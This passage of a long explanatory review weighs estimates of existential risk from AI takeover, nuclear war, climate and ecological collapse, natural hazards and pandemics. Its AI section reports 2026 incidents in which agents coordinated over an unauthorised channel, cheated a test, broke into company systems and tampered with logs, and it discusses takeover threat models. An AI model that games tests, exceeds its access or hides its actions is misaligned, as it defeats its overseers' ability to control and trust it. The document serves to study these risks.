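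The sixth premise would be false if the AI systems went on to create a good future. Carlsmith doubts that any sufficiently intelligent mind would arrive at the right values, as some people expect. He gives the example of a chess program built to lose, where more intelligence would make it better at losing but wouldn't make it try to win. Thorstad cites a different objection from the philosopher Adam Bales, that "disempowerment" has several meanings and some of them fall well short of a catastrophe. This is a fair warning against using the word loosely, but it is less of a problem for a premise about a loss of power that is permanent, nearly universal and unintended.

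### Takeover as part of "AI doom"

Carlsmith leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, or does irreparable harm without seeking power. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published guesses that include more of these catastrophes. His guesses cover the ten years after somebody builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
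|---|---|
| AI systems that humans built take over | 15% |
| AI systems that other AI built take over later | 7% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future in some other way | 15% |
| **Total** | **46%** |

Takeover accounts for 22%, slightly less than half of the total. Christiano defines it as a world governed by AI systems that don't share human values or care much about helping people. He thinks most people would die within the ten years in only about half of these cases. He wouldn't describe the deaths in the third row as coming from AI, although he expects rapid change after its arrival to make them more likely. The last row includes a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments that nobody can undo, and people "driving ourselves crazy".

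Quoting the 46% as the risk from agentic AI therefore more than doubles Christiano's estimate of that risk, which is 22%. The 22% is still well above Carlsmith's original figure, which rises only to 7.9% if we remove his first premise and assume such systems are feasible. The comparison is rough, because Carlsmith's deadline is a calendar date and Christiano's period begins whenever powerful AI arrives.

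Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. He advised people not to defer even to his 15% estimate for systems that humans build, the only one that had much to do with his job. The 15% already accounts for efforts at prevention. Without them, he would put it at around 50%, though he conceded that "no effort" is hard to define. He therefore expects prevention to lower the risk by about 35 percentage points.

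### Why sceptics and worried experts disagree

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views to find out why estimates of AI risk differ so much. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, and two experts on AI or related subjects. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, recruited through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100.

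| Group | AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | At the end | Typical time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 80 hours |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 31 hours |

The final estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the increased attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so even the small convergence was partly due to events outside the discussion. The project used a narrow definition of existential catastrophe, counting only extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny economy for at least a million years. It excluded takeovers that people survive in comfort, which Carlsmith includes. This probably lowers the figures somewhat, but it can't explain why two groups using the same definition were so far apart.

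Misunderstanding did not explain the disagreement well either, because each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately. Different expectations about the next few years were not a good explanation either. Of the questions that could bring the groups closer together, one of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself independently and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

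Nearly everyone agreed with something like Carlsmith's first premise. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. They disagreed about how long AI would take to go far beyond that, how often it would develop goals that threaten humanity, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The typical concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the typical sceptic by 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were close. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30% for a set of very bad outcomes that also included a halving of the population and very low well-being.

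The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on their continents. The sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, and preferred to wait for real-world demonstrations. That is reasonable for short-range forecasting, where people can learn from mistakes, but it works less well for a danger that might not be clearly demonstrated until it was too late to respond. However, the concerned experts were recruited through networks of people already worried about AI, a selection problem that Carlsmith admits also applies to his own friends and colleagues.

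### What AI agents did in 2026

The sceptics have since had some of the real-world evidence they wanted. The best-documented case is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat on the test they were taking. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the results, and tried to tamper with logs.

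It was one of many such incidents. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR grades such incidents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and what it did to hide this.

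The evidence clearly supports Carlsmith's first two premises, as companies are building agents that pursue a goal for days and coordinate with one another. The third and fourth premises are harder to judge. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) treats misaligned goals and power-seeking as separate claims, and the break-in is better evidence for misaligned goals. The agents were trying to succeed on a test in a way that OpenAI had not intended. They did gain access to a real company's systems to do this, which is a small-scale example of the pattern that instrumental convergence predicts. Thorstad's analogy, that he wouldn't rob a bank for money, looks weaker as a result, because these agents broke into a company for a test score. But cheating on a test doesn't require holding on to power afterwards, and the damage was far below a trillion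 dollars.

The test was also about hacking, so the agents were already looking for weaknesses in computer systems. An agent that plans holidays might behave differently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, reports that one agent refused to take part once it had judged the activity malicious. This gives some support to Thorstad's claim that language models can recognise wrongdoing and act on it. But many other agents carried on, even though it was possible to recognise that the activity was malicious.

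METR still wants to know what "motives" led to such behaviour and how training produced them, and the estimate depends heavily on the answer. If agents cheat because developers rewarded high scores carelessly, better training might largely solve the problem. But if they cheat because any strong training towards a goal teaches them to ignore limits, the probability of the third premise should be much higher than 40%.

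The break-in counts against the fifth premise, because OpenAI could still step in. Carlsmith expected warning shots like this, smaller failures that alert people to the danger while they can still act. His fourth premise assumes that people will have had such warnings and not responded well enough. The break-in therefore makes dangerous goals look more likely, but it also makes a successful response look somewhat more likely, and it isn't obvious which effect on the total is larger.

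For the investigation, three people spent a combined six days at OpenAI, mostly examining a single week in July, according to the statement reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That is enough time to establish much of what the agents did, but probably not why they did it. The investigators reported that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A LessWrong commenter objected to the restrictive terms of access and called for an investigation more like those that independent authorities conduct after transport accidents.

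### What researchers and language models answer

Most published figures for AI risk come from asking people for an estimate, not from a worked-out argument like Carlsmith's. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives the results for the 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

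The survey's median happens to match Carlsmith's original estimate, but the question had no deadline and covered every way AI might cause the outcome, including misuse. The survey also predates today's agents. It shows that concern about AI was not confined to a few activists, but it is little help in choosing between estimates of 1% and 20%.

Kauk put the same question to 241 language models from 33 developers in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Loss of control over AI ranked as the most likely primary cause in 88% of answers, ahead of competition between developers, organisational failures and malicious use.

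This close agreement is less impressive because the models almost certainly didn't reach their answers independently. Developers train them on much of the same text, including published estimates and surveys, and adjust their behaviour in similar ways. The models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters 18% of the time, and Kauk notes that more may have relied on these sources without mentioning them.

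A simple formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of n equally reliable estimates have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is worth only as much as this number of independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives the equivalent of about two independent models. At 0.9 it gives 1.1, so the other 240 models add almost nothing to the first. Nobody can measure the real correlation until there is a true answer to compare the models' estimates with. The formula also assumes that the models' errors average out to zero, which they won't if their training text overstates or understates the risk.

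More expensive models gave somewhat higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This could be because more capable models assess the danger better, or because they reproduce expert opinion more closely. Newer models' estimates agreed more closely but were no higher, and letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate. Kauk suggests that a better test would be to keep published estimates out of a model's training data and check whether its estimate is still 10%.

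## Nuclear war and environmental collapse

Researchers have more physical evidence about nuclear war and environmental collapse than about the danger from AI. They can measure soot, temperatures and harvests. The evidence so far suggests that either threat could kill a large share of humanity but is unlikely to kill everyone.

Human extinction is hard to bring about. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, explain that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everybody, in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Bombs, floods and heatwaves kill people in particular places, and nuclear war and environmental collapse affect everyone else mainly through the food supply. Soot from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests on the other side of the world. Warming and the loss of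 soil, fresh water and species also reduce harvests, but over decades.

A large nuclear war would reduce the food supply much faster and further than climate change is projected to. *Global climate change and human health* cites a projection that climate change will cut the food available per person by 3.2% by 2050, causing 529,000 extra deaths through changes in diet and weight. In models of a large nuclear war between the United States and Russia, the world's main crops yield about 90% fewer calories three to four years later. The remaining food would still keep some people alive.

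### The yearly chance of nuclear war

An estimate of the extinction risk from nuclear war is a chain of conditional probabilities:

P(extinction) = P(nuclear use) × P(full-scale war, given use) × P(severe cooling, given that war) × P(no viable population survives the famine, given that cooling)

Parts of this chain have published values. The figure for war below comes from *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, which screens red maple leaves for toxins as a possible emergency food. The soot amounts are the standard scenarios in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026).

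| Link | Published value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Use and escalation together | about 1% a year for full-scale war | two models cited in the maple leaf study |
| Soot in the upper atmosphere | 5 million tonnes (regional war) to 150 million (global war) | the ultraviolet study |
| Famine deaths | over 2 billion (India and Pakistan); over 5 billion (United States and Russia) | ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins |
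| Extinction as a direct result | "unlikely", with no number | ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins |
| The whole chain | 1 in 1,000 per century, for existential catastrophe | Ord |

The 1% annual chance of full-scale nuclear war already includes the chance that a smaller nuclear attack escalates. If the chance of any nuclear use were 2% a year, the 1% would imply that half of such uses grow into a full-scale war. The 1% comes from a study of edible leaves that only reports other people's models, but it is not an unusual estimate. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about existential risk, guesses there is about a 20% chance that nuclear war kills at least half of humanity by 2050, or roughly 0.9% a year.

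The historical record provides a check. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, a little over 80 years ago. The table shows how likely 80 years without nuclear use would be at different constant yearly rates.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
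| 3% | 9% | 95% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The record is therefore fairly strong evidence against a rate of 5% a year, but it barely helps to choose between 1% and 0.1%, favouring the lower rate by a factor of only about two. Laplace's rule of succession, a method for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives 1 in 82, or 1.2% a year. But the rule assumes that every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, so someone who expected low rates to begin with would get a lower answer. The record also doesn't let us estimate the first two links separately, because those 80 years contain no nuclear attack that could have escalated.

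Close calls provide some evidence about the risk of nuclear war. The best-known are the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the false alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995. In at least two of these cases, the outcome may have depended on one officer, Vasili Arkhipov in 1962 and Stanislav Petrov in 1983. If there have been ten such events in 80 years and each had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war, the yearly risk was about 0.6% and the world had a 60% chance of avoiding war in all ten. If each had a 20% chance, the yearly risk was 2.5% and the chance of avoiding war in all ten was only 11%.

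Nobody knows whether the 5% and 20% figures are correct. A false alarm that an officer catches may be evidence that the world came close to war, or that the safeguards work. The number of such incidents is also uncertain, because governments have good reasons to keep them secret.

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), India and Pakistan fought for 88 hours with drones and missiles in May 2025 while engaging in nuclear brinkmanship. In June, Israel and the United States bombed nuclear facilities in Iran. Russia continued to make thinly veiled nuclear threats over Ukraine. Each conflict could have escalated, though none came close to a nuclear launch, as happened in 1983.

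A constant rate is also a simplification. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give a peak of more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, and the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) counts about 12,241 today, over 90% of them Russian or American. The number may now rise again. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, which ended more than half a century of negotiated limits. Russia had already suspended its participation, but the lapse could still affect two links in the chain. Without a treaty, each side knows less about the other's forces, which makes misjudgement more likely, and larger arsenals would allow a larger war.

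### How cold a nuclear winter would be

Nuclear winter starts with burning cities, and its severity depends largely on how high the smoke rises. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot can stay for years in the stratosphere, where the air mixes very little between layers. Sunlight heats the dark particles, the warmed air carries them higher, and winds spread them around the world. Less light then reaches the ground, so temperatures and rainfall drop, and crops get too cold or run out of time to ripen.

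*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent National Academies review that the US Congress requested in 2021, follows the chain from detonation to famine and finds that the uncertainty grows with every step. The uncertainty is especially large about the fires and about how people would respond to shortages. Researchers know little about how much fuel a modern city contains, how rubble burns, or how much soot rain would remove as the smoke rises. The committee did no modelling of its own and had no mandate to consider radioactive fallout, so its report gives no overall death toll.

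Scientists mostly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether a nuclear war would put it there. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, shows that researchers at universities and civilian agencies have usually predicted severe cooling, while those at Livermore and Los Alamos, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, have usually called the danger exaggerated or too uncertain to establish. The split goes back to the 1980s, when the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that even a successful first strike could ruin the attacker's own harvests, and the physicist Edward Teller called him a "propagandizer".

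Ross trusts the civilian scientists more, partly because the weapons laboratories don't collaborate with their critics and benefit from a strategy in which a first strike is credible. That is a fair reason to want independent research, and a United Nations panel plans to publish a study in 2027. But the laboratories' motives aren't evidence about how high smoke rises. Ross admits that the civilian scientists also have political aims, and some of the doubts about soot come from the National Academies committee, which doesn't share the laboratories' interest in weapons.

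Smoke from the Canadian wildfires of 2017 and the Australian wildfires of 2019 and 2020 reached the stratosphere, rose further as the sun heated it, and circled the world for months. This supports one disputed step in nuclear winter models. However, those fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, while the smallest war scenario has 250 times as much, and forests burn differently from concrete cities.

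The death toll also depends on the size of the war. The figure of 5 billion deaths comes from a scenario in which 4,400 warheads explode over cities and industrial areas. The National Academies committee's largest baseline scenario has 2,000 warheads, and the committee thinks a country is more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. Halving the number of warheads wouldn't necessarily halve the cooling, because once the smoke is thick enough, adding more may make little difference. Even so, 5 billion deaths looks more like the result of a very bad nuclear war than of a typical one.

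Soot also damages the ozone layer by heating the stratosphere. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* describes simulations in which 5 million tonnes of soot destroys about 40% of the world's ozone, nearly twice as much as earlier studies found. With 150 million tonnes, the peak loss is about 75%. At first the smoke blocks much of the ultraviolet light, but as it clears, surviving people and plants would face much stronger radiation.

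### Whether anyone would survive

The famine models give a reason to doubt that even the worst of these wars would end humanity. They cover countries that had about 6.7 billion people in 2010. In the largest scenario, the bombs kill 360 million people and more than 5 billion starve within two years, even though people eat half of the grain that would have gone to livestock. About a billion people survive. The models assume that all international trade in food stops and that each country gives as many people as possible just enough to live on. Real rationing would be less efficient, so the toll could be higher.

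Survival would vary greatly from place to place. Most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people. Australia and New Zealand would do much better, because some of their farmland would stay warm enough for wheat, but they might have to cope with large numbers of refugees and the loss of imported goods. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* plans New Zealand's diet on the assumption that all its trade has ended, including trade with Australia.

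How many people starve also depends on what the survivors do. With 47 million tonnes of soot, about 2.5 billion people would go without food if trade stopped. But in the same models, there would be enough for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted no food at home and shared food equally across the world. Such complete cooperation is unlikely after a nuclear war, but the result shows that much of the death toll would come from politics rather than directly from the cold. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether people could eat a balanced diet from foods they could still produce with little sunlight after the release of 150 million tonnes of soot.

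The chance that a full-scale nuclear war would end humanity's prospects is therefore small, but nobody has measured it. Ord's overall risk of 1 in 1,000 implies a value that depends on how likely war is. A 1% yearly chance of war comes to 63% over a century, so the chance that such a war ends humanity's prospects would have to be about 1 in 630 to match Ord's figure. If the yearly chance of war is 0.1%, it would have to be about 1 in 95.

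If a full-scale war has a 50% chance of causing a severe winter, the chance of a severe nuclear winter this century would be about 32%, and most such winters would easily count as global catastrophes. If 1 in 300 of those winters left no viable population, the extinction risk would be about 0.1%. If 1 in 20 did, the risk would be about 1.6%, fifteen times as high. Two people could agree on the chance of war and the number who would starve, yet reach these different estimates because they disagree about whether a scattered billion survivors, or a few million, could sustain a population.

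Fitting a statistical curve to the share of humanity killed in wars since 1400 can give a much lower figure, with a yearly chance of extinction from war of less than one in a billion. But none of those wars darkened the sky, as a nuclear war could. If there is a 1% chance that the curve is a poor guide to nuclear war, and the yearly risk in that case is 1 in 100,000, the overall yearly risk is at least 1 in 10 million. That is at least a hundred times the curve's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the curve is wrong.

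Ord's 1 in 1,000 seems a reasonable middle figure, though an estimate several times higher would be hard to refute. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins add that a nuclear war would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with later threats. Humanity might then fail to stop a pandemic or an asteroid that it could handle today.

### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock, the best-known summary of these dangers, is a picture of a clock whose closeness to midnight represents how near civilisation is to destroying itself. No equation determines the time it shows. The clock first appeared on a magazine cover in 1947, and the artist Martyl Langsdorf chose the original time because it looked right on the page, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

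On 27 January 2026, the board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock four seconds forward, to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The furthest it has been is 17 minutes, at the end of the Cold War. The Bulletin cited the arms race between the major powers, the approaching end of New START, failing climate policy, new biological dangers, and AI, which several governments are adding to their military systems. It also blamed the spread of nationalistic autocracy for making all of these harder to fix.

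Daniel Holz, the physicist who chairs the board, told Shapira that its members consult experts and talk until they reach a consensus, with "no math involved". They mainly ask whether the dangers to civilisation have grown or shrunk over the past year. The Clock therefore records which way a group of well-informed people think the world is moving. It doesn't measure a probability, so the move from 89 to 85 seconds doesn't mean that the risk rose by any particular percentage. It also combines nuclear war with several other threats, without a separate reading for each.

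Holz told Shapira that his estimates of the chance that civilisation will end within roughly a century, from all causes together, centred on about 30% or 40%, perhaps as high as 50%. He said he would be shocked if the true figure were below 20%. He meant a world without electricity or working governments, in which some people may still be alive, so his estimate is compatible with a very low risk of extinction.

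He wants to replace the discussion with a formal equation and has started working on one. He has found that each threat looks manageable alone, but that even weak links between them change the result radically.

### Climate change

The average global temperature in 2024 was 1.55°C above the level of 1850 to 1900, according to World Meteorological Organization figures in the Global Challenges Foundation's report. The Paris Agreement's limits apply to the long-term average, so one year above 1.5°C doesn't breach them. But every year from 2015 to 2024 was among the warmest on record, and national pledges to cut emissions fall far short of what the agreement requires.

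How far warming goes depends on future emissions and on climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, considers 2.5 to 4°C the likely range. If S is the sensitivity and C/C₀ is the concentration divided by its pre-industrial level, the eventual warming is roughly

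warming = S × log₂(C/C₀)

The concentration of carbon dioxide is now about 1.5 times the pre-industrial level, which would lead to 1.5 to 2.3°C of warming if it stayed there. Twice the pre-industrial level would lead to 2.5 to 4°C, and three times would lead to 4 to 6.3°C. The formula used for these estimates leaves out other greenhouse gases and the cooling effect of some pollution, and the full warming would take a long time to occur.

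The IPCC has narrowed its range of warming estimates, which makes the most extreme outcomes look less likely. But its latest assessment also found that several kinds of severe damage begin at lower temperatures than it had previously thought, so each degree of warming may do more harm than people once expected.

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp et al., 2022) argues that researchers have dangerously neglected the worst cases, including extinction. For example, in one model, low clouds over the oceans break up when carbon dioxide reaches 1,300 parts per million, about three times today's concentration, adding another 8°C of warming. The modellers stress that this result is very uncertain. Thawing permafrost might also release methane, which would cause more warming and more thawing.

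Kemp and colleagues make a good case for more research. The shortage of studies should make estimates more uncertain, but it isn't evidence that the worst cases are likely. Ord and MacAskill both looked at the direct extinction risk from climate change and concluded that it is very low. Warming above 3°C could make whole regions uninhabitable and force huge numbers of people to move, as the Global Challenges Foundation warns. But it would have to make every region uninhabitable to kill everyone, and people would have decades to move, change crops or cut emissions, compared with weeks in a nuclear winter.

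Holz accepts that climate change is unlikely to kill as many people directly as nuclear war in the coming decades, but he thinks most of the danger is indirect. Droughts and failed harvests could drive hundreds of millions of people from their homes and start wars over water and farmland, and one of those wars could turn nuclear. Climate change would then be a risk factor, meaning it makes catastrophe from other causes more likely, even though a list of direct causes would attribute all the deaths to nuclear war.

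Suppose climate change raises the yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war from 1% to 1.2%. The chance of such a war within a century rises from 63% to 70%. That is a terrible price, and far more important than anything in the 529,000 deaths from poorer diets. But if only 1 in 630 of these wars ends humanity's prospects, the added existential risk is about 1 in 9,000. This is smaller than the 1 in 1,000 that Ord gives climate change itself. Counting this indirect effect makes climate change look much worse as a global catastrophe and only slightly worse as an existential one. (Other routes, such as weaker governments or more disease, would add to both.)

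### Ecological collapse

Ecosystems could also fail for reasons other than warming. People clear forests, overfish, drain rivers and spread too much fertiliser, and an ecosystem that has absorbed such damage for years can suddenly stop recovering. Irrigation projects shrank the Aral Sea in Central Asia, once the world's fourth-largest lake, by 90% and ruined the fishing, farming and health of the people around it. Warm-water coral reefs may also be collapsing, on a much larger scale.

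The Global Challenges Foundation's report describes the danger of environmental collapse using planetary boundaries, nine limits for things like fresh water, land use and biodiversity. Humanity has crossed seven of them, most recently the one for ocean acidification. According to the report, crossing several thresholds could cause most ecosystems to collapse quickly, which would threaten the planet's ability to support human life.

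The planetary boundaries mark where conditions stop being reliably safe, so crossing seven of the nine does not mean that extinction is approaching. They are based on the stable climate of the past 12,000 years, the only conditions in which there is evidence that complex societies can develop. The outcomes beyond the boundaries are worse, but most are survivable. The Global Challenges Foundation defines a global catastrophic risk as something that threatens the lives of a large part of humanity across several continents, so a risk's inclusion on its list does not imply that it could cause extinction. The list also includes AI, but only for its use in military decisions.

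Several researchers have looked for a path from ecological damage to extinction and not found a convincing one. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a 2018 review by Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza, who argue that civilisation would survive anything short of an extreme and unlikely loss, such as 90% of biodiversity. A large British government review of the economics of biodiversity predicts great harm but describes no direct route to extinction. People depend on ecosystems for food, but a handful of crops provide most of their calories, and farmers can keep growing those in a badly degraded landscape.

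Chemical pollution is a possible exception, because it could affect people everywhere without anyone starving. Some common chemicals interfere with hormones, and researchers have linked them to falling fertility. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider it premature to call this an extinction threat. Extinction by this route would presumably take generations, which leaves time to find the cause.

Kareiva and Carranza think the greatest existential danger lies in the connections between environmental shocks and in how people respond to them. A world that had lost its fisheries and much of its topsoil would have less spare food when a nuclear winter began. But ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think total extinction remains "a very high bar" even for combined disasters.

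### The natural baseline

Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people much as nuclear war does, by filling the upper atmosphere with material that blocks sunlight. They are useful here because their record is much longer than that of nuclear war. Researchers have applied Ord's kind of argument from past survival to the genus *Homo*, humans and their close relatives, which has lasted roughly two million years. They put the yearly extinction risk from natural causes below 1 in 870,000, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. If the risk were that high, the genus would have had only about a 10% chance of lasting this long.

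By the same 10% standard, 80 years without nuclear war rule out only yearly rates above about 2.8%. The two limits differ so much almost entirely because the records differ in length.

Individual natural threats fit the low figure. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was about ten kilometres across and struck 66 million years ago. Astronomers have tracked 95% of the asteroids larger than one kilometre, and Ord puts the chance that one that large hits the earth in the next century at 1 in 120,000. Estimates for eruptions as large as that of Toba, in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, range from one every 60,000 years to one every 6 million. Later evidence makes it unlikely that Toba nearly wiped out humanity, as some scientists once thought.

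Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, has pointed out a weakness in the baseline. Early humans lived in small groups that found their own food, whereas most people today depend on power grids and long supply chains. A large eruption could kill a far greater share of the population now than it did then. But Toba's survivors had no grain stores, greenhouses or warning, and there were far fewer of them, so it isn't clear that modern humanity is easier to wipe out.

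## Natural and engineered pandemics

Infectious disease has killed far more people than asteroids, volcanic eruptions and nuclear weapons combined. Ord nevertheless puts the existential risk from natural pandemics at only 1 in 10,000 this century. He puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, more than 300 times higher, which is why they are usually ranked second to AI.

A survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks found a similar gap. According to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, the median participant gave natural pandemics a 0.05% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and engineered ones 2%. The estimates were proportionally much closer for a pandemic that kills more than a billion people, at 5% for natural and 10% for engineered. Participants apparently thought that a natural pandemic could kill that many people but would almost certainly leave survivors.

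Evolution gives some support to this view. A pathogen that quickly kills the people it infects has less time to spread, so natural selection often works against the deadliest strains. A person designing a weapon would try to escape that trade-off.

### Twenty-five centuries of epidemics

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) collects death tolls for 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll is 76,000 but the average is 4.9 million, because a few enormous epidemics account for most of the deaths. On the paper's central estimates, only two epidemics, or about one every 1,200 years, killed more than a tenth of everyone alive: the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century (29%) and the Black Death in the fourteenth (35%). The old figures are very rough, and estimates of the toll of the Plague of Justinian range from 25 million to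 100 million.

Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the distribution of epidemic death tolls has an extremely fat tail, meaning the probability of an epidemic falls only slowly as its death toll rises. Above 200,000 deaths, an epidemic ten times as deadly is still about a quarter as likely. They got much the same result after randomly changing every toll by up to 20%, and after leaving out up to seven epidemics.

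Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a larger dataset, with 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They measured each epidemic's intensity i, the number of deaths per year for every thousand people in the world. The share of epidemics with at least intensity i is

H(i) = (1 − p₀) × (1 + ξ(i − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here μ is 0.001, the lowest intensity the formula covers, and p₀ is 0.62, the share of epidemics below that intensity. The fitted values are σ = 0.0113, which sets the scale of the curve, and ξ = 1.40, which sets how slowly it falls.

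The 1918 influenza had an intensity of 5.7. By the formula, about 1 in 285 epidemics are that intense. Marani and colleagues expect one every 400 years at today's rate, which implies roughly 0.7 new epidemics a year. The other two rows below apply the same calculation to higher intensities.

| Deaths per thousand people per year | Share of epidemics | Chance per year | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|
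| 5.7 (as in 1918) | 1 in 285 | 1 in 400 | 22% |
| 100 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 3,100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 11,400 | 1 in 16,000 | 0.6% |

Even the first row is uncertain. *Pandemic risk* cites an insurance-industry model in which the yearly chance of an influenza outbreak on the scale of 1918 is 0.5% to 1%, two to four times the figure in that row. Marani and colleagues also warn that environmental change could triple the rate at which new diseases emerge, which would roughly triple the chance of an extreme epidemic.

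### Why the curve can't be extended to extinction

The figure in the last row is too high to be the chance that a natural pandemic kills everyone. It would be about sixty times Ord's estimate, and if the yearly risk had always been 1 in 16,000, *Homo sapiens* would have had only about a 1 in 250,000 chance of surviving its first 200,000 years.

Humanity's record of survival may understate the risk of extinction, because only a species that survived can look back on its record. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, modelled this bias and found that it usually changes the highest risk compatible with the record by less than a factor of two. If the risk had been very high, most of the few species that survived to develop science would have done so early and would have a short history. The bias is large only if developing science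 takes a long and nearly fixed time, which they consider implausible. A better reason for caution is that aircraft can now carry a natural disease to places it would never have reached in the past.

The last row is also based on a misreading of the measure. Intensity measures how fast an epidemic kills, so one that killed 2% of humanity in a week and then stopped would score above 1,000.

Even the shape of the tail is uncertain. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal curve could fit them as well as the fat-tailed curve, though its tail eventually falls much faster. The two curves almost coincide over the range of recorded epidemics but separate beyond it. With Corral's fitted values, the chance that an epidemic on the list would kill eight billion people is about 1 in 120 on the fat-tailed curve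 and 1 in 3,000 on the log-normal. We cannot tell from recorded epidemics which estimate is closer, and both are far too high to fit humanity's long survival.

To kill everyone, a disease would have to reach isolated populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and keep spreading as people hid from it, and the curves don't account for these obstacles. Disease has occasionally helped to wipe out a species, such as a rat on Christmas Island, and it has nearly destroyed whole human communities. The Western Abenaki of North America lost 98% of their people after Europeans arrived, but several unfamiliar diseases struck them at once, which is unlikely to happen to the whole world in a natural pandemic. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible work that describes a plausible path from a natural pandemic alone to extinction.

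### The argument about engineered pandemics

Humanity's long survival is not evidence about the risk from weapons that earlier humans never faced. Nature has already produced each of the worst traits of disease separately. Some diseases kill nearly everyone who goes untreated, and others have infected more than 95% of a population. No existing disease combines such traits, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, argue that advances in biotechnology might allow people to combine them.

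Governments have the most resources to engineer a pandemic. At least eleven states had biological weapons programmes during the twentieth century, and the Soviet programme developed agents that were more harmful and harder to treat than natural ones. Historians have recorded 18 cases of actual or possible use between 1915 and 2000. There is no evidence that any programme aimed at a weapon that could end humanity, and a state would have little reason to want one that would also kill its own people. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that an unstable rivalry could make a doomsday threat look useful as a deterrent.

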